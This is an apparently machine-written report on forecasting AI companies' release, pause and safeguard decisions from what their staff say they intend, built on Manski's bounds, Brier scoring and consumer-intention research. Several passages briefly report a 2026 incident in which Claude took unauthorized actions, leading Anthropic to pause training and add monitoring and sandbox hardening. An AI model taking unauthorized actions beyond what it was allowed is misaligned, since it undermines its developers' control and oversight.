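# Forecasting AI developers' decisions from what practitioners say they intend

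## Stated intentions and the AI company decisions they concern

A stated intention is a person's answer to a question about what they or their company plan to do. Market researchers have long collected such answers to predict sales. In *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, Morwitz reviews about 60 years of this research and concludes that purchase intentions do predict sales, though imperfectly. Journalists, investors and policy researchers now put similar questions to companies that build large AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. They ask when a model will come out, whether the company will hold it back, and which safeguards will come with it. However, these companies' plans can change. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and most computation-heavy stage of building it, from November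 2026 to January 2027, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Practitioners, the people who build, test, secure or release AI systems at a developer, are closest to such plans and know more than outsiders do. But much of what settles a decision is unknown to them when they are asked about it.

### Intentions, expectations, commitments and norms

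A practitioner asked in December about a model still in testing could give several kinds of answer. "We plan to release in March" is a stated intention, which describes the current plan without estimating what might disrupt it. "I think we will" is an expectation, a belief about what will happen, whether planned or not. A person's intention and expectation can differ: an engineer who has watched several launches slip may report March as the plan and privately expect May. "70 percent" is a probability forecast, an expectation expressed as a number from 0 to 100 percent, which anybody can score afterwards without guessing how sure the speaker was. "We will not release unless the model passes our security tests" is a commitment, a public promise to act in a certain way, here with a condition attached. "We should not release it" is a norm, an opinion about what the company ought to do, which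 is compatible with any belief about what it will do.

Wide agreement among experts about what AI developers should do can be mistaken for a forecast of what they will do. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what developers should do, and 51 replied. An average of 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each statement. The proposed practices included pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities were discovered, publishing the results of internal risk assessments, and treating a model's use inside the company much like its release. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly than academics did, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. These answers are not predictions, because an employee can endorse a pause and still be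 quite sure that the chief executive will never order one.

Commitments look much closer to forecasts, and the most detailed ones are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections it will then put in place. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A typical rule requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry once it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have security controls together with protections against misuse before any external deployment. At the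 higher "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what they are. But the developer writes these rules, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can amend the text. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and the company dropped its commitment to pause in the February 2026 version. OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August 2026, after its model Astra neared the critical threshold for cyberattack capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

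A framework is therefore weaker evidence about a future decision than its wording suggests. A footnote to Anthropic's old commitment to pause let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the commitment as binding, but Williams and Freund thought, even before the change, that Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause. A company can also pause when no commitment in force clearly obliges it to. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it paused some of its training later that year.

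Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduces a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In this report's terms, these goals are a company's stated intentions, and they can still have some predictive value even though they are nonbinding. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them, including the launch of ambitious research projects on information security. This is limited evidence because it covers only two early goals, and a company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones.

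### The decisions and who takes them

AI developers are repeatedly asked about six decisions. The table shows who usually makes each one and what people outside the company can observe.

| Decision | Who usually decides | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining | Chief executive, with senior research leads | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| Internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it) | Team leads for routine use; safety committee and chief executive for the most capable models | Little, and mostly afterwards, in the company's own reports |
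| General release (to the public or to all customers) | Chief executive and other top managers, on a safety committee's advice and under board oversight | The release itself, to the day |
| Adding or dropping a safeguard | Researchers and team leads design it; top managers settle those in the safety framework | Changes to the published framework, and some blocked requests; rarely the internal security controls |
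| Publishing test results | Top managers; the board in special cases | The document and its date, but not what the company left out |
| Pausing | A team lead for a single training environment; the chief executive for a whole model | Often nothing until the company discloses it |

The upper levels of this hierarchy are fairly well documented. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments reviews the safeguards for a model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the group may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and that the company's leadership then makes the final decision. A Safety and Security Committee of the board, which OpenAI (2025) says was formed in May 2024, oversees major releases. At Anthropic, before the 2026 rewrite, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a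 model was far enough below a threshold. The new policy gives the board a formal vote in one case. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the company's risk report. For smaller decisions, the table is based on how engineering companies ordinarily work, since the frameworks deal mainly with dangerous models and top-level approval.

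The person who answers a survey is seldom the person who decides. When a researcher says "we plan to release in March", they are passing on what they have heard about a plan made several levels above them. A chief executive who says the same thing is describing their own intention, though a board, a regulator or a failed test may still change the plan.

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, a written test that settles whether the event happened, so it matters what outsiders can observe. A general release is easy to observe, but evidence of an internal deployment depends largely on what the company chooses to report. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, include an internally deployed model only if the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*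 mentions that Anthropic restricted internal use of one model while testing continued, which the public learned because the chief executive announced it. Pauses are the hardest to observe. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a slowdown in parts of development and testing that the company disclosed only later. Any count of pauses from public sources is therefore likely to be too low, by an amount that outsiders cannot calculate.

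### Unseen drivers

An unseen driver is anything that will affect a decision but that the respondent does not know about when asked. It may be an existing fact or a future event. Four kinds stand out at AI developers.

The plans that shape a company's decisions can be hidden even from its own staff. In 2024 Anthropic said it intended to introduce security controls with several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and separate compartments for sensitive assets, including training techniques. By November 2026 it had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These measures are meant to prevent theft, but they also mean that an engineer outside a compartment may know little more about the work inside it than a well-read outsider does. A survey that treats all employees as equally informed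 will therefore average informed answers with guesses.

Rivals' moves matter because the leading companies are so close together. In remarks reported by ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the American AI companies are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. A competitor can easily release something new after a practitioner states an intention but before the company makes the decision. Anthropic also promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and if the costs are comparable. Even an employee who knows the policy well cannot say which safeguards the company will have in a year, because that depends partly on what competitors do.

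Test results and incidents often arrive late and can be hard to interpret. Anthropic expected its capability thresholds to give clear answers, but they did not. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it said that passing was not strong evidence of high risk either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A respondent may therefore know the test, the threshold and the rule but still be unable to predict how managers will interpret the result.

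Incidents can overturn plans quickly. After Claude took unauthorized actions in 2026, Anthropic paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and to harden its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run during training and tests. Axios reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers security tasks, and had product teams stop developing new features. A product engineer who had honestly described the next quarter's features shortly before these changes would have given a wrong forecast.

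Law and finance also influence a company's decisions from outside. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, so some decisions about publication are less voluntary than they were. Amodei has called for rules that would go much further and let regulators block even internal training or deployment. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, noted that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it covers, and found it hard not to imagine a strong market reaction had a listed company taken the same steps. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later it announced its training delay, and the shares closed 15.9 percent higher. One day's trading does not establish what investors will reward, but a forecaster who expected them to punish a slowdown would have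 been wrong that day.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

Testing whether stated intentions predict decisions requires a comparison and a scoring method. The usual comparison is the base rate, the share of past decisions of the same kind that went a certain way. If a developer has met six of its last ten announced release dates, the base rate for the next one is 60 percent. The difficulty is deciding which past decisions are of the same kind. Anthropic amended its scaling policy seven times in 32 months, which is the relevant count for forecasting whether the text will change at all. The count is much smaller for forecasting a complete rewrite, because Anthropic describes only the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite.

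A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the events to which they give a 70 percent chance happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the stated probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

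Take an invented case in which a company plans ten releases and makes six of them on time.

- A reader who treats each plan as certain (p = 1) scores 0 on the six successes and 1 on the four failures, an average of 0.40.
- A reader who ignores the company's plans and gives the base rate of 60 percent every time scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.
- An informed employee gives 80 percent to five of the releases, of which four come out on time, and 40 percent to the other five, of which two do. The score is (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20.

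The reader with the base rate and the employee are both perfectly calibrated, but the employee scores better because the employee can partly tell which releases will happen on time. Exaggerating also does not improve a forecaster's expected Brier score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

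In the example, the reader who assumed the company would carry out every plan forecast worst, even though the company may have been sincere about all ten. To forecast from plans, a reader also needs to know who is speaking, how often such plans hold, and which unseen factors could still change the company's decisions.

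## What an honest, well-informed answer leaves open

Respondents can be sincere, judge their chances correctly and still see many of their plans fail, because later events intervene. Until the late 1980s researchers often overlooked this. Economists saw that people often did something other than what they had told interviewers, and generally ignored stated intentions. Demographers used them to forecast births, but tended to treat a gap between intended and actual births as an error to be explained. The economist Charles Manski objected to both practices in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989; journal version 1990). He found that intentions and behaviour could match quite loosely even if respondents made the best predictions possible at the time.

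### Manski's best case

Manski considers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a school-leaver expects to be working next October. He writes s for everything the respondent knows when answering, and z for the later events that will also affect what the respondent does. Behaviour depends on both, so he writes it as y(s,z), which equals 1 if the person does the thing and 0 if not. A school-leaver with a job offer (part of s) will be working in October unless the employer closes first (part of z). Manski describes z as future events, but existing facts the respondent doesn't know affect the forecast in the same way, so z can include them too.

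Two assumptions make this the best case. The first is that respondents have rational expectations, meaning they know how their behaviour depends on z and how likely each value of z is, given s. They therefore know the true value of P(y=1|s), the probability that they will act given what they know now. The second is that respondents want to answer correctly and consider both kinds of error equally bad. They then say "yes" (i = 1) when P(y=1|s) is at least 1/2, and "no" (i = 0) when it is at most 1/2.

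The researcher sees the answer but not s. Still, everybody who said yes has a probability of at least 1/2, so the average among them must also be at least 1/2. By the same reasoning the average among those who said no is at most 1/2:

P(y=1|i=0) ≤ 1/2 ≤ P(y=1|i=1)

The share of the whole population that acts is a weighted average of the two groups:

P(y=1) = P(y=1|i=1) × P(i=1) + P(y=1|i=0) × P(i=0)

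This share is lowest when exactly half of those who said yes act and nobody else does. It is highest when everyone who said yes acts, together with half of those who said no. Since P(i=0) is 1 − P(i=1), the limits are:

½P(i=1) ≤ P(y=1) ≤ ½[1 + P(i=1)]

If 80 percent say yes, between 40 and 90 percent will act. The range is always 50 percentage points wide. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the share who would say yes, but it does not narrow the range, because a yes can mean anything from an even chance to certainty.

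Suppose everyone in a population has a 51 percent chance of acting. All of them correctly say yes, so the survey result is 100 percent, and 51 percent act. If the chance were 49 percent, all of them would say no, and 49 percent would act. A two-point change in the true probability moves the survey result by 100 points and behaviour by two. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) uses the same example to show that differences between individuals' intentions and their behaviour do not, in general, average out in a large group.

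In an American survey of 1970, 40.5 percent of women said they intended to have more children, and 34.0 percent had more in the next five years. Manski's limits for that survey run from about 20 to 70 percent, so the gap does not need to be explained by the women misjudging the future. The demographers Charles Westoff and Norman Ryder suggested that the women had failed to foresee how unfavourable the times would be for having children, and they may have been right.

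Answers that give a number raise the same difficulty. Norling (2021), in *Using intentions to predict fertility*, found that childless women in a long-running American household survey intended, on average, to have more children than they later had. The two averages can differ even if every woman knows her chances exactly and reports her most likely number. A woman with a 60 percent chance of two children and a 40 percent chance of none would answer "two", but women like her would have 1.2 on average. Norling could predict the number of children more accurately using only whether a woman intended to have another child.

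### Cautious and eager answers

Few people mind a wrong yes and a wrong no equally. An engineer may look foolish for announcing a release that then slips, but loses little by doubting one that then happens. Let a be the loss from a wrong yes, b the loss from a wrong no, and p the probability of the event. Saying yes has an expected loss of (1 − p)a and saying no has an expected loss of pb, so the respondent says yes when p is at least a/(a + b). Manski's later paper calls this threshold π. It is 1/2 when the losses are equal, and 0.8 when the loss from a wrong yes is four times the loss from a wrong no. The wording of the question can also change the threshold, since respondents may want more confidence before saying they "expect" something than before saying it "is likely".

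With π in place of 1/2, the same steps give P(y=1|i=0) ≤ π ≤ P(y=1|i=1), and for the whole population:

πP(i=1) ≤ P(y=1) ≤ π + (1 − π)P(i=1)

The table applies this formula to three thresholds and three survey results. Each cell shows the lowest and highest percentage of people who could go on to act.

| Respondents say yes from a chance of | 10% say yes | 60% say yes | 90% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
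| 20% (eager) | 2–28 | 12–68 | 18–92 |
| 50% | 5–55 | 30–80 | 45–95 |
| 80% (cautious) | 8–82 | 48–92 | 72–98 |

When 60 percent of a group say yes, as few as 12 percent may act if the group says yes readily, but at least 48 percent will if it is cautious about saying yes. The range for the share who will act is narrowest, at 26 points, when nearly everyone in a cautious group says yes or nearly everyone in an eager group says no. A forecaster therefore learns most when, for example, a security team that seldom promises anything says a release will go ahead.

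The formula works only if the researcher knows the threshold π and all respondents share it, and Manski assumes both. If the researcher knows only that thresholds lie between 20 and 80 percent, and 60 percent of respondents say yes, the share who actually do it could be anywhere from 12 to 92 percent. Asking respondents for a percent chance instead of a yes or no removes the threshold.

### Testing the limits on real surveys

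If respondents answered as in the best case, at least half of those who said yes should later act, and at most half of those who said no. This should hold within every group the researcher can distinguish, such as men and women. Manski checked this with a survey of Americans who had left high school in 1972. In the autumn of 1973 they stated what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later they reported what they had done. His results for men were as follows.

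| Activity | Did it, among men who expected to | Did it, among men who did not expect to |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 80% | 42% |
| Academic courses | 67% | 6% |
| Military service | 67% | 1.2% |
| Vocational courses | 16% | 3% |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% |

The answers about work, academic study and military service are consistent with the best case. For example, 43 percent of men expected to take academic courses and 33 percent did, well within the limits of 22 and 72 percent. The answers about vocational courses fall far outside the limits. Only 15 or 16 percent of the men and women who expected to take such courses did so. Among all men, 17 percent expected to take them, which puts the lower limit at about 9 percent, but only 5 percent did. Women's answers about academic study and homemaking stayed within the limits, and their answers about military service fell slightly outside one of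 them.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since nearly 10,000 men answered the question about work and even the smallest group in the analysis had 158 members. The two questionnaires differed a little. The later one covered only the first week of October and let respondents tick several activities. Manski set these differences aside but acknowledged that they might matter.

A single threshold lower than 1/2 cannot explain the school-leavers' answers about both vocational courses and work. Of the men who said yes to vocational courses, 16 percent took them, so the threshold for courses could have been 16 percent at most. Of those who said no to work, 42 percent ended up working, so the threshold for work must have been at least 42 percent. Both items were in the same question, with the same wording. The men either applied very different standards to the two activities or misjudged at least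 one of them.

The fertility survey gave better results. Of the women who intended in 1970 to have more children, 66 percent had done so by 1975, compared with 12 percent of those who did not intend to. Interviewers also asked the women who wanted more children whether they intended to have the next one within two years. Of those who said yes, 41 percent did, as did 29 percent of those who said no. In the best case, at least half of those who said yes would have had a child in time, so 41 percent is too low. The answers to both questions would fit the best case if women said yes whenever they saw the chance as above about 35 percent, but one can nearly always find such an adjustment after seeing the data. Manski deliberately offered no explanations of this kind, and said that understanding how people answer survey questions would take serious research.

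Even so, the women's answers were much more informative about whether they would have another child than about when. The share who had one differed by 54 percentage points between women who answered yes and no to the first question, but by only 12 points for the second. Questions about an AI model's release date resemble the second question.

### Questions with more than two answers

Surveys often offer a scale, such as "this quarter" or "next quarter". Das, Dominitz and van Soest (1998), in *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, extended Manski's analysis to such ordered answers. They found that respondents with the same beliefs who treat the two errors alike give the same answer to a yes/no question, but their answers on a scale depend on which single point of those beliefs they choose to report, even if they favour neither early nor late errors.

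An engineer asked when a release will come can honestly give three different answers based on the same beliefs. For example, the engineer might think the release has a 35 percent chance of coming in the first quarter, 25 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third, and 30 percent in the middle of the following year. The most likely quarter is the first. The median, the point at which the release is as likely to have happened as not, falls in the second. The mean date is nearly eight months away, in the third, because the possible long delay makes the average later.

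Each way of answering implies a different test. If people report the most likely category, more of those who chose a given category should end up in it than in any other. If they report the median, no more than half of that group should end up below the category and no more than half above. If they report the mean, the group's average outcome should lie inside the category. To check this, the researcher needs actual amounts and some knowledge of where respondents drew the boundaries.

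Das and his co-authors applied these tests to Dutch heads of household, who predicted each year from 1984 to 1988 whether their income would fall strongly, fall, stay the same, rise or rise strongly over the next twelve months. Most groups did reasonably well. For example, 67 percent of those who predicted no change later reported none, and 48 percent of those who predicted a rise reported one, more than any other outcome. But of the 2,139 predictions of a moderate fall, only 25 percent came true, and 53 percent were followed by no change. These households were too pessimistic under all three readings. The pattern remained when the researchers used detailed income figures, so poor memory of the past year does not explain it.

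No single degree of caution explains all of these households' apparent errors. Someone who fears an unexpected loss more than an unexpected gain may report a point below the median of the outcomes they think possible. But in 1986–87 the people who predicted a strong fall would have had to report a point no higher than about the 35th percentile, and those who predicted a rise a point no lower than about the 42nd. Das and colleagues note that Dutch household incomes had fallen by about 5 percent a year from 1982 to 1984 before recovering, and that this may have left people pessimistic for years. They also considered another explanation, which applies to every test described so far.

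### Shared shocks

These tests compare probabilities with the shares of people who later act. The comparison is fair only if the unseen events largely differ from person to person, so that good and bad luck cancel out. Averaging does not remove what economists call an aggregate shock, which changes the outcome for all respondents at once.

Suppose that 10,000 school-leavers each have a 60 percent chance of finding work, and that their outcomes are independent. Asked whether they expect to find work, all of them say yes, and very close to 60 percent do. Now suppose that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 80 percent find work in a good year but only 40 percent in a bad one. Each person's chance is still 60 percent, so all of them are still right to say yes. In a bad year, however, only 40 percent of them find work, which seems to break Manski's limit although nobody has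 made a mistake. Surveying a million people would not help, because they would all face the same economy.

In the extreme case Manski describes, a single event decides the outcome for everyone with the same information, so the share of them who experience it is either 0 or 1, whatever its probability was. He saw no obvious shock between late 1973 and October 1974 that could explain the school-leavers' results. The Dutch households made the same error in several consecutive years, which makes a single shock a less plausible explanation, though a run of favourable shocks could still have produced the error.

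In *Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2020) formally analyze how much a researcher can learn when a shared shock is possible. In their example, a person's income depends on a fixed personal level, an economy-wide shock and individual luck. An honest forecast includes the best available guess of the economy-wide shock, and whatever that guess misses shifts everyone's income by the same amount, c. Average income then differs from the average forecast by c, even though every forecast was the best possible.

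If an analyst assumes that the shock adds the same amount to everyone's income, or multiplies it by the same factor, the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome gives an estimate of the shock. The analyst can then remove the shock and check whether the remaining spread of outcomes fits the forecasts, but can no longer treat the gap as evidence that people were too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the shock may affect people in more flexible ways, the researchers prove that any pattern of beliefs is arbitrarily close to one that rational respondents could have held. No test that meets a mild continuity condition can then detect irrational beliefs more often than it wrongly rejects rational ones. For yes/no events, the researchers' basic test amounts to comparing the average stated probability with the share of events that happened, and a shared shock distorts that comparison.

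### One company, one event

Most of Manski's analysis applies to predictions of any yes/no event, including events outside the respondent's control. His example is economists who predict whether unemployment will rise. The analysis therefore applies to practitioners who predict what their employer will do. If an honest and well-informed engineer with a threshold of 1/2 says the company will release a model by March, the release has at least an even chance given what the engineer knows.

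Such answers are harder to interpret when a survey collects many of them about the same release. When 100 consumers say whether they will buy a car, each answer concerns a separate decision, so if 90 say yes and the best case holds, between 45 and 95 of the 100 should buy. Employees who say whether their company will release a model are all forecasting one event, which is Manski's extreme case. Even if 90 out of 100 employees say yes, there is only one outcome to count, and 45 to 95 percent is not a range for its probability. The value of the 90 matching answers depends on whether those people know different things or have all read the same product plan, a problem for any method of pooling their answers.

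A wrong prediction therefore does not prove that the employees answered irrationally. If a release had a 70 percent chance of happening and every employee knew it, all of them would rightly say yes when asked whether it would happen, and in 30 percent of such cases all of them would be wrong. When a hundred employees are wrong at once, they may have been deluded or told to sound confident, but they may also have judged the odds correctly.

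A correct forecast also proves little. Employees who always predict that their company will go ahead are right whenever it does. The average of many people's forecasts can be accurate even when the individual forecasts are poor. When D'Haultfoeuille and his co-authors examined what American household heads expected to earn, the average forecast was not significantly wrong, but their fuller test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational. They could not reject rationality for people with college degrees, but the forecasts of people without degrees departed from it substantially.

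A rough calculation shows how little a reader can learn from one decision. Suppose a well-informed group of employees says yes only to planned releases that have a 70 percent chance of going ahead, while a loyal group says yes to every planned release, and 40 percent of those go ahead. A reader sees a yes in a survey and thinks either group is equally likely to have answered. If the release goes ahead, the probability that the well-informed group answered rises from 50 to 64 percent (0.7 / 1.1). If it doesn't, the probability falls to 33 percent (0.3 / 0.9). Surveying a thousand members of the same group instead of a hundred changes neither figure. But if the group says yes to ten separate releases and seven go ahead, the probability reaches about 86 percent, provided that the ten outcomes are independent.

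Some decisions inside a company are made separately by many teams. If a survey asks a hundred team leads whether their own teams will use a new model for routine work, it covers a hundred behaviours, and Manski's limits apply roughly as they do to consumers. They stop applying if top management restricts the model for everybody, since that order is a shared shock. For releases, pauses and the start of pretraining, a forecaster can collect more outcomes only by following more decisions, over several years or at several developers. Developers are not independent either. If ten of them expect to release a model by June and one new law delays them all, a forecaster learns little more from the ten delays than from one.

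## How often plans are carried out, and what overturns them

Manski's limits show how much behaviour could differ from stated intentions even if everyone answered honestly and judged the odds correctly. Psychologists, market researchers and economists have also measured the actual difference by asking people or firms about their plans and later checking what they did.

### What people do after stating an intention

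In *The Theory of Reasoned Action*, Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988) pooled research on 87 behaviours and found an average correlation of .53 between people's intentions and what they then did, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intentions predicted goals, such as losing weight, less well than acts a person can simply perform. An AI release is closer to a goal, because no single employee can bring it about.

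A correlation of .53 does not mean that people carry out 53 percent of their intentions. It measures how well the answers separate those who will act from those who won't. For yes/no questions, let q be the share of people who say yes and p the share who later act. A group's conversion rate is the share of its members who later act. If c₁ is the conversion rate of those who said yes and c₀ that of those who said no, the correlation is:

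r = (c₁ − c₀) × √[q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))]

When the number of people who say yes equals the number who later act, the square root equals 1 and the correlation is the difference between the two conversion rates. The fertility survey that Manski examined nearly meets this condition, and its conversion rates of 66 and 12 percent give a correlation of about .56.

But the same correlation can go with very different conversion rates. In every row of this table it is .53.

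| Say yes | Later act | Conversion rate, said yes | Conversion rate, said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 57.7% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 95.3% | 42.3% |
| 70% | 50% | 67.3% | 9.5% |

A yes can therefore mean a 58 or a 95 percent chance that the person will follow through, depending on how common the behaviour is. In the last row, the survey overstates behaviour by 20 percentage points, which the correlation does not show. Besides the correlation, a forecaster needs the base rate and some record of how much people overstate.

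The table also shows why it is unwise to take answers literally. Suppose half of the people say yes and half act. A forecaster who assigns 100 percent to every yes and 0 percent to every no gets a Brier score of 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. A forecaster who knows the conversion rates and assigns 76.5 percent to a yes and 23.5 percent to a no scores 0.18.

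Correlations also don't show whether the intention produced the behaviour. People who intend to exercise next month often exercise already. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experimental tests that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of the untreated group but outdid only about 64 percent of them in behaviour. So if an argument makes an AI company's managers keener to delay a release, the company's conduct will probably change less than their stated plans do.

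Some purchase intentions predict sales much better than others. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (2007) found that intentions correlated more strongly with purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for things people use up quickly, and over short horizons than over long ones. Correlations were also higher when researchers asked about a specific product or brand instead of a whole category, and when they had people compare several products. By analogy, asking "Will your company release this model by June?" should work better than asking "Will your company release more capable models?", though the answer should still be a less reliable guide for a frontier model because it is a new product.

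Sincere plans can fail because people's intentions change. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, separate such changes from errors in how people report their intentions. If a company cuts the price of a computer by 30 percent after a survey, demand will rise, but the survey answers could not have reflected the price cut. People may also fail to act on an unchanged intention, perhaps because the shop has run out of the product. Morwitz's further examples for car buyers include a lost job, an expensive repair at home, higher interest rates and a delayed launch of the model they wanted.

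Morwitz notes that people who don't intend to buy something seldom do. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) points out that they can still account for most of the buyers, because they are often the largest group. If 100 of 1,000 households plan to buy a car and 60 of them do, while only 10 percent of the other 900 buy one, then 90 of the 150 buyers, or 60 percent, had no plan to. Pauses in AI development probably resemble these unplanned purchases. Companies seldom schedule them, so a survey that asks only about plans will miss most of them.

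### Armstrong's six conditions and a model release

In 1985 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong listed six conditions under which intentions should help a forecaster: the event is important, the respondent has a plan, the respondent can carry it out, new information is unlikely to change the plan before the date in question, the answers come from the person who decides, and that person reports the plan correctly.

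Armstrong and colleagues thought that car purchases met these conditions well. A car is expensive, and people usually plan the purchase. An accident or a lost job will upset some of these plans, but they expected such events to have little effect on the total over a year if the sample was large enough. One of their American data sets had more than 124,000 respondents in each half-year. They expected intentions to be less useful for wireless telephone service in the 1990s, because subscribing took less planning and the market was changing fast.

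Armstrong and colleagues compared forecasts from purchase intentions with extrapolations of past sales in four data sets, one on French cars, two on American cars and one on American wireless service. The forecasts from intentions were more accurate in all four. Combining several of them reduced the errors to about two-thirds of those from extrapolation. Lee, Elango and Schnaars (1997) had found the opposite for American cars and houses, so the advantage may depend on how the forecaster uses stated intentions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend correcting stated intentions with data on past purchases where possible.

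The release of a major AI model easily meets the condition of importance. The people working on it will have thought about the date, which they may not have done for a minor change to a content filter. They usually also have a plan for at least the next few months, because a launch requires testing, documentation and enough computing capacity to serve customers. For a release two years away, there may be no plan yet, in which case even an engineer who answers sincerely will be guessing.

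A household with enough money can buy a car this weekend, but it is less clear that a developer can carry out its plan. Before a release, the developer must finish training, satisfy its own safety process and, in some places, meet legal requirements. Each of these steps can delay a release that everyone involved still wants.

The condition about new information is the hardest to meet. Anthropic's two-month delay of its next pretraining run shows how quickly even a near-term plan can change. Safety tests make the problem unavoidable, because companies run them to learn things that may change the plan. A release date stated the day after testing ends is therefore much better evidence than the same date stated the day before testing ends. A forecast of a single release also cannot rely on changes of plan partly cancelling out, as they do across thousands of car buyers.

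A survey of engineers also fails the condition that respondents be the people who decide, and even executives may not report their plans accurately. They may have to keep a launch date confidential, or may want investors and rivals to expect an earlier one.

Under these six conditions, intentions have a fairly narrow use in forecasting. A senior manager's private answer about a launch three weeks away, given after testing has finished, could meet all of them. An engineer's answer about next year's model meets only the first and perhaps the second.

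### How firms depart from their investment plans

Business investment is a closer analogy to AI development than buying a car. A firm draws up a plan, managers at several levels approve it, and the firm revises it as conditions change. In the 1950s the economist Franco Modigliani and his co-authors looked for a systematic explanation of the gap between what firms planned to spend and what they spent. Modigliani and Weingartner (1958), in *Forecasting Uses of Anticipatory Data on Investment and Sales*, related the gap to surprises in the firms' sales. A simple version of such a realisation function is:

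actual investment = planned investment + b × (actual sales − expected sales)

The coefficient b is how much the firm changes its investment for each dollar by which sales differ from its forecast. Suppose a firm plans to invest $100 million, expects sales of $500 million, and has a b of 0.2. If sales are $560 million, it will invest 100 + 0.2 × 60 = $112 million. If sales are $450 million, it will invest $90 million. In both cases the firm follows the same policy and reacts to sales it did not foresee, but an observer who compares only the plan with the outcome would call both results forecasting errors.

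To estimate b, a researcher needs records of several past plans and the sales the firm expected when it made each one. If the firm has already signed contracts for its new machines, b will be close to zero, because the firm can hardly change its plan. If the spending is only budgeted, b may be much larger. Two firms that report the same plan can therefore differ widely in how likely they are to carry it out.

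On the day the firm states its plan, the plan itself is the best forecast if the firm's sales expectation is the best available, because the expected surprise is then zero. The formula becomes useful when the forecaster has newer or better information. For example, an analyst who sees halfway through the year that sales are running above the firm's expectation can raise the investment forecast without asking the firm again.

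The same reasoning applies to a release date. In an invented example, a developer plans to release a model on 1 March and expects safety testing to take six weeks. In its past launches, each extra week of testing delayed the release by about 0.75 weeks, because other work continued in the meantime. If testing takes ten weeks, the forecast moves back by 0.75 × 4 = 3 weeks, to 22 March. The forecaster can make this correction only if they asked how long the developer expected testing to take, as well as when it planned to release.

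A straight-line formula suits delays better than cancellations, because a slightly worrying test result may change nothing while a very worrying one may end the release. AI developers have also released too few major models for anyone to estimate b with much confidence, and their testing procedures have changed from one model to the next.

For decades from the late 1940s, the U.S. Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies how much they expected to spend on plant and equipment. Individual companies often missed their plans by wide margins, but many of these errors offset one another, so total spending usually came much closer to the total planned. The errors offset one another less in 1950. The Korean War broke out that June, and companies spent more than they had planned at the start of the year.

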